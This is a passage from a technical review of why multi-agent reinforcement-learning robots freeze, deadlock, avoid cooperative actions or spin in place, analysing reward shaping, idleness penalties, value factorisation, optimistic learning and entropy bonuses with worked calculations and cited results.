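Zhang and colleagues tried to make a learned policy safe without making it freeze. They trained a robot with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m arena and tested it with up to 21. Besides the usual collision penalty, the robot received a shaping reward for approaching its goal and keeping its distance from people. They scaled down the distance part as more people came near, so that in a crowd it wouldn't outweigh the reward for approaching the goal, and changed the weight of the whole shaping reward linearly over training. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal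 without a collision.

| Method | 11 pedestrians | 17 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 95.8 | 92.6 | 79.6 |
| Shaping without density scaling | 97.8 | 91.6 | 80.4 |
| Shaping with density scaling | 96.2 | 94.0 | 86.4 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 87.8 | 74.8 |

Density scaling helps in crowds denser than those in training, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only five seeds and standard deviations reached 7 points. The results show that a robot can keep moving with this kind of shaping, but not that shaping gets a stopped robot moving again. With the full method, the robot froze in under 1% of timesteps, but the robot without shaping must also have been moving, since it reached its goal safely in 95.8% of episodes. The comparison doesn't include freezing rates for the versions without shaping or scaling, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the changing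 weight.

### Deadlock between robots

Mutual waiting is the two-agent form of the same sum, since what a robot risks by going depends on whether the other goes too. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway and have one chance to move. The team earns 1 if exactly one goes, nothing if both wait, and loses $C$ if both go. If robot 2 goes with probability $q$, robot 1 can expect $(1-q) - qC$ from going and $q$ from waiting. Going is better only if

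$$q < \frac{1}{2 + C}$$

With $C = 5$, robot 1 should wait if it thinks robot 2 will go more than a seventh of the time.

Robots with separate policies can settle into roles, where one goes and the other waits. Robots that share a policy and see mirror images of the same scene can't, and the best they can do is for each to go with probability $1/7$. If a tester then always takes the most probable action, both robots will wait forever, even though they occasionally went through the door in training. If the robots can try again at every step and there is no penalty for taking longer, they do even better by going less and less often. This is one case where a step penalty is plainly useful.

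In *LIVEPOINT*, Chen and Chandra (2025) also attribute deadlocks to symmetry, such as similar distances to the goal and nearly equal speeds. Their controller estimates how symmetric an encounter is and slightly changes the robots' speeds before they get stuck. In simulated doorways and intersections, they report no collisions, no deadlocks and a 100% success rate. Because the controller is hand-designed, these results are stronger evidence for their account of the cause than for any conclusion about training.

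Another approach brings in a planner when robots get stuck. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo et al., 2025) adds a deadlock detector to a trained navigation policy. The detector triggers when a robot and a neighbour are both slow and the neighbour is making no progress, when a robot has taken too long to reach its next waypoint, or when two robots are about to collide. A planning algorithm called Push-and-Rotate then works out on a small grid how the nearby robots can get past each other, and gives each one a list of closely spaced waypoints. The trained policy follows these, then returns to its original route. The table shows how often all the robots arrived within 1,000 steps without a collision.

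| Scene and number of robots | Policy alone | With planner |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway, 4 | 15.63% | 100.00% |
| Doorway, 6 | 47.95% | 98.44% |
| Doorway, 8 | 39.34% | 95.45% |
| Corridor, 4 | 8.82% | 100.00% |
| Corridor, 6 | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Corridor, 8 | 0.00% | 100.00% |

The paper reports 100 trials per setting, but these figures can't all come from 100 trials, which would give whole percentages. (15.63% would fit 10 out of 64.) The differences are large enough that this hardly affects the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that the planner needs a map and the robots' positions, and its guarantee holds only if the local problem is solvable and each connected part of the grid has at least two free cells. The planner also relies on the trained policy to move the robots, so it can free robots that are stuck in a particular place, but not a team whose policy has stopped moving. Jams can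 also come from the learning dynamics, not just the reward.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping is the usual remedy when success is too rare to learn from, but careless shaping creates new problems. In an early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for progress towards its goal, so it learned to ride in a loop and keep collecting them.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

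$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero in the final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term is the same for every policy that starts from $s_0$, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

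According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the guarantee covers tasks that go on forever or end in an absorbing state. Robot training usually has a time limit, and if the designer doesn't set the potential to zero when time runs out, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return. The progress term in Chauhan and Bera's arena may be an example. If it works as assumed above, it is a potential of −0.35 times the distance to the goal, without discounting, and the average loss of 0.17 from guessing is exactly this leftover term. Adding a reward of 0.35 per metre of remaining distance when the episode ends would cancel it, so a wrong guess would no longer reduce the return.

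The result carries over to teams, but it requires potentials that depend on the state and not on the other agents' actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that shaping then shifts each agent's value by the same constant for every joint policy, so no agent gains a new reason to deviate. The set of equilibria therefore stays the same, including the bad ones, so standing still remains an equilibrium in the corridor if it was one before shaping.

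An even simpler objection for policy gradients is that adding a constant to the expected return $J$ doesn't change its gradient. If two corridor robots each set off less than a fifth of the time and followed the true gradient, they would learn to stand still exactly as they would without the constant.

Shaping can change how well the agents estimate that gradient from limited experience. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potential. The shaping therefore acts as a good first guess about where to go, which helps a robot that has never seen success but gives it no lasting reason to move. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee to potentials that change during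 training, and notes that the theorem doesn't determine whether learning gets faster or slower. Anyone who changes the potential while training from stored experience should recompute both potential terms in the shaping reward with the current version.

Partial observation weakens the theory further. Zhang and colleagues compute their potential from the full simulator state, which the robot can't see, and don't claim invariance. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes in robotics have come from direct shaping rewards that lack this guarantee. Automatic methods share the main limitation, which is that preserving the equilibria also preserves the bad ones. *ARMS* (2026), which generates shaping rewards for teams that rarely succeed, proves that the equilibria stay the same if the new rewards rank all trajectories as the old ones did. To remove a bad equilibrium,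 the designer has to change the game itself, which risks creating another bad one.

### Penalties for idleness

The most direct change is to penalize the robot for standing still. A penalty of $i$ per idle step adds $iH$ to the left side of the condition. In the illustrative case, if $K$ were 0.5 instead of 0.31, a penalty of about 0.0012 per step would make moving worthwhile, because it would apply 160 times to a robot that stood still.

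Such a penalty rewards any motion, whether or not it brings the robot closer to its goal. A robot can avoid the penalty by jittering, or by turning on the spot if turning counts as movement. The penalty also punishes a robot that waits at a doorway for good reason, so two robots that should take turns may both push forward.

Adding a reward for being near the goal does not necessarily help. *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025) penalizes agents on a grid for staying in any cell except their goal, and otherwise gives them a reward of 1 divided by their distance from it. An agent that paces between a cell at distance 1 and one at distance $\sqrt{2}$ avoids the penalty and averages about 0.85 per step, not far below the reward of 1 for being on the goal. If arriving ended the episode, pacing could easily earn more. Penalizing a lack of progress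 over several seconds is safer than penalizing low speed, although it also penalizes a robot that has to take a detour.

### Introducing collision penalties gradually

The beginner and the skilled robot above can tolerate very different collision penalties, which is a good reason to start with a low one. At each checkpoint, the logged success rate and number of collisions give an estimate of the limit on $C$. If the penalty rises faster than the robot's skill, it will cross that limit and the robot may stop moving again, but if the penalty stays low for too long, the robot learns to keep going despite collisions.

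Recent work has mostly softened what happens after a collision rather than the penalty itself. *SEA-Nav* (2026) trains four-legged robots, and at first a collision seldom ends the episode. As the robot gets better at reaching its goal, collisions end more episodes, and the robot restarts from about 2 seconds before the crash to practise avoiding it. A separate penalty for these endings keeps it from crashing on purpose. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) allows a fixed number of collisions per episode so the robot can retry a difficult spot. Robots reached a given success rate with less training, and small allowances gave the most consistent gains. Both methods give a robot early in training more chances to learn that moving can succeed, but direct evidence that they help a robot recover once it has settled into standing still is hard to find.

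Ending the episode at a collision can produce the opposite failure. If every step carries a penalty $c$, a robot that crashes at step $t$ avoids a further penalty of $c(H-t)$. With the illustrative numbers, crashing at step 20 avoids 0.56, so crashing is better than standing still if the collision penalty is below that. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) penalizes a robot arm for every step and for its distance from the goal. In preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode, the policy without the extra safety reward collapsed to a collision rate of 100%. This may be because crashing avoided later penalties, although other explanations are possible. The final design let the arm pass through obstacles with a penalty of 0.2 per step.

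### Activation rewards and early termination

An agent can also collect a steady reward by standing still. In *Scalable Multi-Human Cooperative Manipulation via Commander-Executor Coordination*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to walk to an object, grasp it and carry it along a path. During the approach, a humanoid earned a reward at each step based on its position, direction and speed. Some stayed near the object and never started to carry it, because they kept collecting this reward as the episode continued. This happened in the first stage of training, which used a single humanoid, so a partner could not have caused it.

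Huang and colleagues first added an activation reward, worth 1 once the humanoid came close enough to start the carrying phase. They observed during training that this alone was not enough, but give no figures. They then ended the episode whenever the humanoid made less than 0.2 m of progress in one second, so that it could not keep collecting reward by lingering. They also started 80% of episodes near the object, so that the humanoid practised carrying more often. The finished system followed test paths successfully in 86.5% of trials, but their ablations don't separate the effect of the activation reward from that of early termination.

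Early termination works here because lingering earned reward. Where each step carries a penalty, early termination encourages standing still. Chauhan and Bera's vehicle takes 40 steps per second, so ending its episodes after one second without progress would reduce the total penalty for standing still from 0.64 to 0.16. The designer would have to add a termination penalty of at least 0.48 to avoid making the problem worse.

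### Sweeping the rewards

When several reward terms interact, searching over their weights may be quicker than reasoning about each one. boxingbytes at first wanted the food-gathering agents to learn from a single penalty of −1 for dying, but later accepted sweeping the rewards as long as the main metric stayed fixed. In one stable configuration, agents received 1.0 for collecting food, 0.63 for eating it, −0.46 for stealing and −0.001 per timestep, and they solved the task in under 25 million steps. Across the sweep, the rewards for collecting and eating mattered a great deal, while a continuous reward for health added little.

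As in the test that removes a single penalty, the metric should be success or distance travelled, not the return. Otherwise a team that stands still can rank first in the sweep because it incurs the smallest penalties.

A sweep that tries each set of weights only once also selects for lucky runs, so the best few configurations need to be rerun with new seeds before anyone concludes that the weights made the difference.

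## When acting without a partner is punished

Sometimes a movement earns a reward only if a teammate makes it too. While the team is still exploring, most attempts fail for lack of a partner, and each robot may learn to avoid the movement before the others have learned to join in. This is relative overgeneralisation, the same preference for safety that kept the first agent out of the risky branch in Boutilier's game.

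### Two predators and one prey

The standard test is a predator-prey game on a grid. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which eight predators hunt eight prey. A predator can move in four directions, stay put, or attempt a capture if it is on the same cell as a prey. The team earns 10 if at least two predators attempt to capture the same prey at the same step, and loses $c$ if only one does.

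Suppose two predators share a cell with a prey, and the partner attempts a capture with probability $q$. Attempting earns $10q - c(1-q)$ on average. Not attempting earns $-cq$, because the team still pays when the partner attempts alone. Attempting is therefore better only if

$$q > \frac{c}{10+2c}$$

An untrained partner that picks uniformly among its six actions attempts with probability 1/6, or 0.167. That is above the threshold for $c=2$ (0.143) but below the one for $c=5$ (0.25); the threshold equals 1/6 at $c=2.5$. With $c=5$, an attempt loses 2.5 on average and any other action loses 0.83, so both predators attempt less often. This makes attempting even less worthwhile for each of them, until both stop attempting.

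Even with $c=2$ the margin is small. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the probability of a random action falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. A partner that doesn't yet prefer capturing attempts it in only a sixth of its random actions, so its probability of attempting a capture drops below 0.143 after about 7,500 steps. Stored episodes from the early phase extend this period somewhat, but the predators still have to learn the value of capturing quite early.

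The number of harmless actions matters as much as the penalty. A partner that chooses uniformly among $n$ actions meets the threshold only if $n < 2 + 10/c$, which for $c=5$ means at most three actions. A designer who gives the robots more headings to choose from could therefore cause a collapse without changing the reward.

The two-predator sum leaves out two features of the full game. A third predator may be on the same cell, which makes an attempt more likely to succeed. But a capture removes the predators that made it, so waiting has some value.

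### The climbing game and risk dominance

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier described the same problem in 1998 with their climbing game. Two agents each pick one of three actions and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a partner that chooses at random, action a averages −6.3 for either agent, while c averages 1.7 for agent 1 and 3.7 for agent 2. Both therefore start with c and earn 5. Agent 1 can then improve to 6 by switching to b, and agent 2 can follow to reach 7. They stop there because an agent that tries a alone gets −30, and reaching 11 requires both to switch to a at the same time.

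Game theorists describe a similar conflict with the term *risk dominance*. In a game with two actions per player and symmetric payoffs, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner who picks each action with equal probability. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium, which need not be the one with the highest payoff.

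Risk dominance doesn't fully explain why the predators fail. The bar $c/(10+2c)$ is below one half for every $c$, so if their only choices were to attempt or not, attempting together would be risk-dominant however large the penalty. They fail because five of their six actions are harmless, so an untrained partner attempts much less than half the time. Risk dominance is a better explanation when rewards are individual and only the lone hunter is penalised. The bar is then $c/(10+c)$, and never attempting is risk-dominant once $c$ exceeds 10.

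### Stable points in value factorisation

Many teams learn by value factorisation, which also divides credit among the agents. The method approximates the value of each joint action, $Q_{jt}$, by a function $Q_{tot}$ of one value per agent. $Q_{tot}$ is built so that if every agent picks its own highest-valued action, the result is the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. QMIX, the best-known version, requires that $Q_{tot}$ never fall when an agent's value rises. Each agent's actions must therefore rank in the same order under $Q_{tot}$ whatever its partners do. The predators' payoffs violate this, because attempting a capture is better than not attempting one if a partner joins in, and worse if none does.

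Tao and colleagues ask where such a learner can settle. Their analysis follows the greedy joint action, the one in which every agent picks its own favourite:

1. Fix the current greedy action. This also fixes parts of the training loss that gradient descent doesn't adjust, such as which joint actions the team mostly tries.
2. Minimise the loss, which gives a new $Q_{tot}$ and a new greedy action.
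3. Repeat from the new greedy action until it no longer changes.

A *stable point* is a greedy action that this procedure returns unchanged. It is strongly stable if every minimum of the loss returns it, and weakly stable if only some do. A method is guaranteed to reach the best joint action from any start only if that action is strongly stable and every other action is unstable.

Tao and colleagues observed teams that stopped capturing, but they did not prove that "nobody attempts" is a stable point of the predator-prey game. A short calculation shows this for two predators. Suppose neither predator's greedy action is to attempt a capture, and each takes a random action 5% of the time. Each then attempts once in 120 steps, so a lone attempt happens about once in 60 steps and a joint one about once in 14,400. If QMIX ranks attempting below the other actions, its only large errors are on the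 rare joint attempts. If it ranks attempting first, it must value lone attempts at least as highly as doing nothing, and it is wrong about those far more often. For a penalty of $c=5$, the mean squared errors are 0.016 and 0.41. Ranking attempting first for only one predator gives 0.21. The loss is therefore lowest when attempting is ranked below the other actions for both predators, so the greedy action does not change. With no penalty, ranking attempting first fits perfectly, and "nobody attempts" is not stable. It becomes stable once $c$ exceeds about 0.7.

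Weighted QMIX (WQMIX) multiplies the error by a factor $\alpha < 1$ for joint actions that are no better than the current greedy one, so lone attempts count for less. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the same calculation gives a threshold of about $c = 2.5$, so WQMIX should escape at a penalty of 2 but not at 5.

| Penalty $c$ | Bar for the partner | "Nobody attempts" stable in QMIX | In WQMIX | Result with eight predators |
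|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No | All methods did well |
| 2 | 0.143 | Yes | No | WQMIX did adequately |
| 5 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes | Earlier methods avoided capturing, with returns near 0 |

The results in the last column, from Tao and colleagues, fit the calculation well, perhaps better than one would expect from a model with only two predators.

WQMIX can also leave the best joint action after finding it. Tao and colleagues give a payoff matrix in which that action is not a stable point for any $\alpha$.

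QPLEX, another variant, can represent the predators' payoffs but can still get stuck. It adds up the agents' highest values and subtracts a weighted amount for each agent that doesn't take its highest-valued action. When attempting is no agent's highest-valued action, the joint attempt has a higher payoff than $Q_{tot}$ allows, and training shrinks its weights towards zero. Once those weights reach zero, the remaining underestimate no longer changes the agents' own values, so their highest-valued actions stay the same. Tao and colleagues found a game in which QPLEX has three stable points, only one of them optimal, and another in which QPLEX can get stuck but QMIX easily finds the optimum.

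ResQ adds a correction that can only lower $Q_{tot}$, and switches it off for the current greedy action. Its only stable point is the best joint action, so "nobody attempts" can't be stable. However, the best action is only weakly stable, because other solutions with zero loss rank a different joint action highest. A team can therefore find the best action and then lose it, and ResQ's scores fluctuated a lot in the predator-prey task.

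### Removing inferior actions round by round

Tao and colleagues' own remedy, multi-round value factorisation, lets the agents choose several times before they act. The first round is ordinary factorisation. In each later round, the learning target for a joint action $u$ is its improvement on the previous round's choice $\bar u$, with negative values set to zero:

$$\max\{Q_{jt}(u) - Q_{jt}(\bar u),\ 0\}$$

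For predators that chose not to attempt in the first round, $Q_{jt}(\bar u)$ is 0. A joint attempt is still worth 10, but the penalty for a lone attempt becomes 0. The second round is therefore the game without a penalty, where attempting is the obvious choice.

A three-by-three example in the paper shows the whole sequence.

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 8 | −12 | −12 |
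| Second action | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Third action | −12 | 0 | 5 |

QMIX settles on the 5 because its best fit has a mean squared error of 36.2, compared with 45.6 for the best fit that ranks the 8 first. In the second round, the target for the 8 is 3 and all other targets are 0, so the agents switch to the 8. In the third round, all targets are 0 because nothing improves on the 8, so the agents keep it.

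The method rests on a theorem that an action with the lowest target is never a stable point. Tao and colleagues proved this for an idealised QMIX that always finds the best fit, with agents that take random actions jointly and at a low rate. Under these assumptions, each round must improve on the last until the team reaches the optimum. In practice, the method also needs a good estimate of $Q_{jt}$, and it can't estimate the value of a joint success that the team has never had.

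With three rounds, the method did best at every penalty where the comparison separated the methods, including 5. As the penalty grew, the share of decisions made in the second round rose from 30% to nearly 50%, and about 5% needed a third round. The method's limits appeared in random one-step games where agents earn a positive reward only if their choices match in a hidden way. With three agents and five actions each, one joint action in 25 earned a positive reward, and the method always found the best one. With five agents and eight actions each, only one in 4,096 did, and the method still beat the others but no longer found the best joint action reliably.

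The method's main drawback is that robots can't use it if they have to act without a communication link. At every step, the agents need to know what their teammates chose in the previous round, and a joint value network determines when to stop. Some of the method's advantage could come from this extra information, but an ablation suggests that not all of it does. Agents that chose in several rounds without the subtraction and clipping did worse in the predator-prey task. The extra rounds also need more computation, and learning started slowly in one of the benchmark's battle scenarios.

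### The same trap for policy gradients

Policy gradient methods have the same problem, as seen with the corridor robots. If the two predators attempt a capture with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected reward is $(10+2c)pq - cp - cq$. Its slope in $p$ is $(10+2c)q - c$, which is positive exactly when $q$ is above the threshold $c/(10+2c)$.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give a simpler game that doesn't even need a penalty. Two agents choose between a and b. They earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. With $p$ and $q$ as the probabilities of a, the expected reward is

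$$J = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq$$

and the slopes are $3q-1$ in $p$ and $3p-1$ in $q$. If both probabilities are below 1/3, both agents choose a less and less often.

Suppose both probabilities start at 0.3 and the step size is 0.5. The slope is −0.1, so both fall to 0.25. The slope there is −0.25, so they fall to 0.125, and the next step takes them to zero. Over these three steps, the expected reward rises from 0.67 to 0.69, 0.80 and finally 1. The learning curve would show steady improvement even though the team is moving away from the solution worth 2.

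A single learner controlling both agents could shift probability directly from (b, b) to (a, a), and every such shift would raise the reward. Agents with separate policies can't do this, because the first one to shift toward action a only creates mismatches. Neural-network policies also commonly use a softmax output, which multiplies the slope by $p(1-p)$, so an agent that chooses action a only 1% of the time changes very slowly even if its partner has started to cooperate.

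### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learning

One remedy is to put less weight on disappointments, on the assumption that many of them are the partner's fault. Let $\delta$ be the usual Q-learning error, the difference between what an agent has just experienced and what it expected:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Ordinary Q-learning adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$, where $\alpha$ is now the learning rate. Three older methods treat negative errors differently.

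- **Distributed Q-learning** ignores them. It adds $\max(\delta, 0)$, so $Q$ keeps the best result seen so far. It also changes the agent's chosen action only when that maximum rises, which helps partners settle on the same one of several equally good solutions.
- **Hysteretic Q-learning** adds $\alpha\delta$ if $\delta$ is positive and $\beta\delta$ if it is negative, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$.
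- **Lenient learning** ignores a negative error with probability $1 - e^{-\kappa T(s,a)}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant. The temperature $T(s,a)$ falls each time the agent tries that action in that state, so the agent gradually becomes an ordinary learner.

The table gives the calculated values at which attempting and not attempting settle for the two predators with $c=5$. It assumes small learning rates, $\beta = \alpha/10$ for the hysteretic learner, and low starting values for the distributed learner. In each cell, the value of attempting comes first.

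| Learner | Partner attempts 1 time in 6 | Partner attempts 1 time in 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.5 / −0.8 | −4.9 / 0.0 |
| Hysteretic | 5.0 / −0.1 | −3.8 / 0.0 |
| Distributed | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |

Hysteretic learning prevents the collapse early on, while partners still make frequent attempts, but at this setting it would not restart a team that has already stopped. Distributed Q-learning could, but only after two random attempts coincide.

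An optimistic agent can mistake luck for a good action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal chance and another always gives 5. The first averages 0, but distributed Q-learning values it at 10 and hysteretic learning at about 8.2, so both prefer it. A robot on a slippery floor or with noisy sensors will face many such actions. Lenient learners eventually correct the mistake because their leniency runs out. But if it runs out before the partners have learned to cooperate, they go back to avoiding actions that are punished without a partner.

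The measured gains from hysteretic learning can be small. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several learners on a task where two agents tilt a table to keep a ball in the middle. Over ten seeds, ordinary independent Q-learning scored 167.1 and hysteretic Q-learning scored 167.9. That difference has a standard error of about 1.4, so it is no real evidence that hysteretic learning helps. The ordinary learners did well, which suggests that the trap was weak or absent in this task.

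### Risk-seeking objectives

Zhang, Li and colleagues replace these rules of thumb with an objective that favours high outcomes. Instead of the average of an uncertain return $X$, the agent maximises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right]$$

The designer sets the degree of optimism by choosing $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the best possible outcome. It can also be read as the return the team would get if its choices shifted in a favourable direction, minus a penalty for the size of the shift.

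For predators with $c=5$ and untrained partners, attempting is the better choice when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.09. If the partner attempts only once in 120 steps, this threshold rises to about 0.47. As with hysteretic learning, preventing collapse takes much less optimism than recovering from it.

In a small grid world, Zhang, Li and colleagues placed a safe equilibrium at one position and a better equilibrium at another, where a deviation by either agent brought a penalty of 10. Ordinary learners mostly ended up at the safe position, while risk-seeking learners mostly ended up at the better one. The learners had exact values in this test, so sampling noise could not affect them. On the ball-balancing task, the best risk-seeking setting scored 169.2, about 1.3 points above hysteretic learning, with a standard error of about 0.8. The learning rule in that test assumes that the same state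 and actions always lead to the same next state, which removes the noise that makes optimism dangerous.

An agent can also be optimistic at first and realistic later. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) starts with a positive $\lambda$ and lowers it to zero, so that the final policy maximises the ordinary return. In its example, the reward is 2 if both agents choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 otherwise. If both start by choosing a 90% of the time, a averages 0.8 and b averages −8.4, so agents that take turns to improve settle on a and receive 2. With $\lambda$ above about 0.55, agent 1 prefers b, agent 2 then follows, and they receive 6.

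Their method also changes each policy only partway towards its new best reply, so that the agents don't stop trying alternatives too soon. This mattered a great deal in Dec-Tiger, a benchmark where two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and have to agree on which door to open. Each step of listening gives the team a reward of −2. Over 100 steps, the versions without partial updates scored exactly −200, the score for always listening and never opening a door. Partial updates alone raised the score to 91.9, and adding risk-seeking raised it to 120.3. In a task where two agents must push together to move a large box, partial updates alone scored 771 over 100 steps and the full method scored 2,352.

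These are large effects, but Sinha and colleagues were planning with a known model, not learning from experience. They also reported the best result from five starting points and tuned the settings for the full method, which puts the reduced versions at a disadvantage. The full method does not always find the best solution either. The best published score for the 100-step Dec-Tiger is 170.9, although that policy can use more memory.

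### Gradients that look further ahead

Some cooperative moves are rewarded only after several steps, which makes a non-moving policy harder to escape. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) traces this to the policy gradient, which measures the effect of changing the policy at one step and then following the old policy. If a small change makes a new action occur with probability $d$, taking it twice has probability $d^2$, which shrinks faster than $d$ and so drops out of the gradient.

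In one example, two agents can each be in state 0 or state 1. They earn a reward of 3 per step if both choose 0 and 10 if both choose 1, but each loses 5 whenever it switches. Two agents settled in state 0 would be much better off in state 1. If they switch for only a single step, however, they lose a combined 10 switching to state 1 and another 10 switching back.

DeWeese and Qu address this by drawing a complete set of policies for the team and holding it for $k$ steps before drawing again. This gives the agents time to benefit from the switch and makes them switch together. In this example, the bad solution stops being a local optimum at $k=3$. In another, where two agents have to leave one pair of buttons for a better pair further away, this requires $k=7$.

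The general guarantee is much weaker than these examples suggest. It bounds the loss by $8\gamma^k g_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $g_{max}$ is the largest cost or reward in one step. In the switching example, this bound rules out the bad solution only once $k$ reaches 23. The computation grows with $k$ and with the number of possible team policies, which is 16 in the first example and 576 in the second. So far the evidence is limited to proofs and toy problems with known dynamics. The method also needs a common source of randomness during training, so robots that learn entirely separately can't use it.

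### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for staying random, so partners keep trying to act for longer. Zhang, Shi and colleagues proved that a strong enough bonus removes the bad local optima in their setting. The team then converges to the best solution for the reward plus the bonus, which may differ from the best solution for the reward alone.

In their game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, giving each agent a bonus of $\iota$ times its entropy removes separate local optima from the combined objective once $\iota$ reaches 0.75. At that value, the agents choose a about 91% of the time and earn 1.66 on average instead of 2. A calculation specific to this game shows that about 0.33 is enough, and the agents then earn 1.99. The coefficient of 0.01 common in PPO code would be far too small on this reward scale.

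The bonus can be reduced once both agents are above the threshold, since the ordinary gradient then leads to the good solution. Until then, many attempts will fail. That is acceptable in simulation, but less so for real robots if an agent acting alone could drop a load.

### Choosing an equilibrium

In the predator-prey game, capturing together and never attempting a capture are both equilibria. One view of the remedies above is that they influence which equilibrium the team reaches without making the agents better learners. The hysteretic predator's estimates are less accurate than the ordinary predator's, since it values an attempt at 5 when an attempt loses 2.5 on average. But if both predators make this mistake, both attempt a capture, and attempting becomes worthwhile.

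A theorem by Zhang, Li and colleagues supports this view. For deterministic policies, the risk-seeking objective equals the ordinary return, and the points where it can settle are exactly its equilibria. Training can therefore still end with agents never attempting, though optimism makes this less likely. The modest results on the ball-balancing task are also consistent with this view, as are Tao and colleagues' results on StarCraft battles, where one agent's choice at a single step seldom matters much and extra rounds added little.

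If the only difficulty is which equilibrium the team reaches, a simpler remedy may be enough. A designer could first train the predators without a penalty, then introduce it once they capture prey reliably. The threshold $c/(10+2c)$ is always below one half, so two predators that both attempt a capture more than half the time should keep attempting however large the penalty becomes. This follows from the two-predator model and still needs to be tested in the full game.

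## Why agents spin in place, and movements that exploration never tries

Optimistic learning and entropy bonuses help only if the agents sometimes try the movement they need. A predator can attempt a capture with a single action, but a wheeled robot needs dozens of consistent commands to get anywhere. Ordinary exploration varies each command separately, so the robot may never make the trip and may instead spend all of training driving in a small circle.

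### Constant commands and small circles

A wheeled robot that drives at speed $v$ while turning at rate $\omega$ follows a circle of radius

$$r = \frac{v}{|\omega|}$$

An agent moving at 0.2 m/s while turning at 1 rad/s follows a circle of radius 0.2 m and completes a lap in 6.3 seconds, which looks like spinning on the spot. A straight line requires a turn rate of exactly zero, so almost any constant command produces a circle. A policy whose output hardly depends on its observations will therefore circle even if the reward does not favor turning.

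Penalties can then tighten the circle. Suppose a robot starts out driving at 0.5 m/s and turning at 0.5 rad/s, which traces a circle of radius 1 m. Collisions come mostly from driving, so a collision penalty lowers the speed but has little effect on the turn rate. When the speed has fallen to 0.1 m/s, the radius is 0.2 m. This explanation is an inference, but saved checkpoints can test it. If it is right, the speed should fall during training while the turn rate stays about the same.

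The radius should be calculated from the logged motion, not the commands. In *Push the Limit* (2026), a simulated humanoid commanded to run a circle of 18.6 m ran one of 24.2 m or 146.7 m, depending on the reward used to train its turning.

### Why a learner might keep turning

No published study seems to have measured a team, with or without learned messages, that collapsed to spinning in place. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) trains three robots with a reward that discourages "ineffective turning". Its designers evidently thought the problem likely, but the reward doesn't show that it occurred. Explanations for teams are therefore based on results from single robots and on calculations from the reward function.

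The closest documented case is a single robot that has to find a viewpoint from which it can see a target. *Sight Over Site* (Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot rotating in place until time runs out, and penalises it for staying put. The other rewards suggest part of why it rotates. At each step the robot gains up to 0.2 for facing the target and loses 0.05 for the time. A timeout after 100 steps and a collision each carry a penalty of 10. Without the penalty for staying put, a robot that faced the target and went nowhere would end with about +5, while one that set off and crashed at once would get about −10. This explains a robot that swings from side to side in place, but not one that turns full circle, because facing away from the target loses up to 1 per step and a full turn loses about 0.25 per step on average.

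A robot may also turn because it doesn't know where its goal is. If no heading is better than any other on average, the reward doesn't correct a slight bias towards turning one way. Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina (2023) report results that give some evidence for this in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning*. Their best robot reached its goal in 96.9% of episodes from the starting positions it had trained on, but from new positions it reached the goal in only 35.5% and turned more. They suspected that the network was ignoring the goal's coordinates and had memorised what the route looked like.

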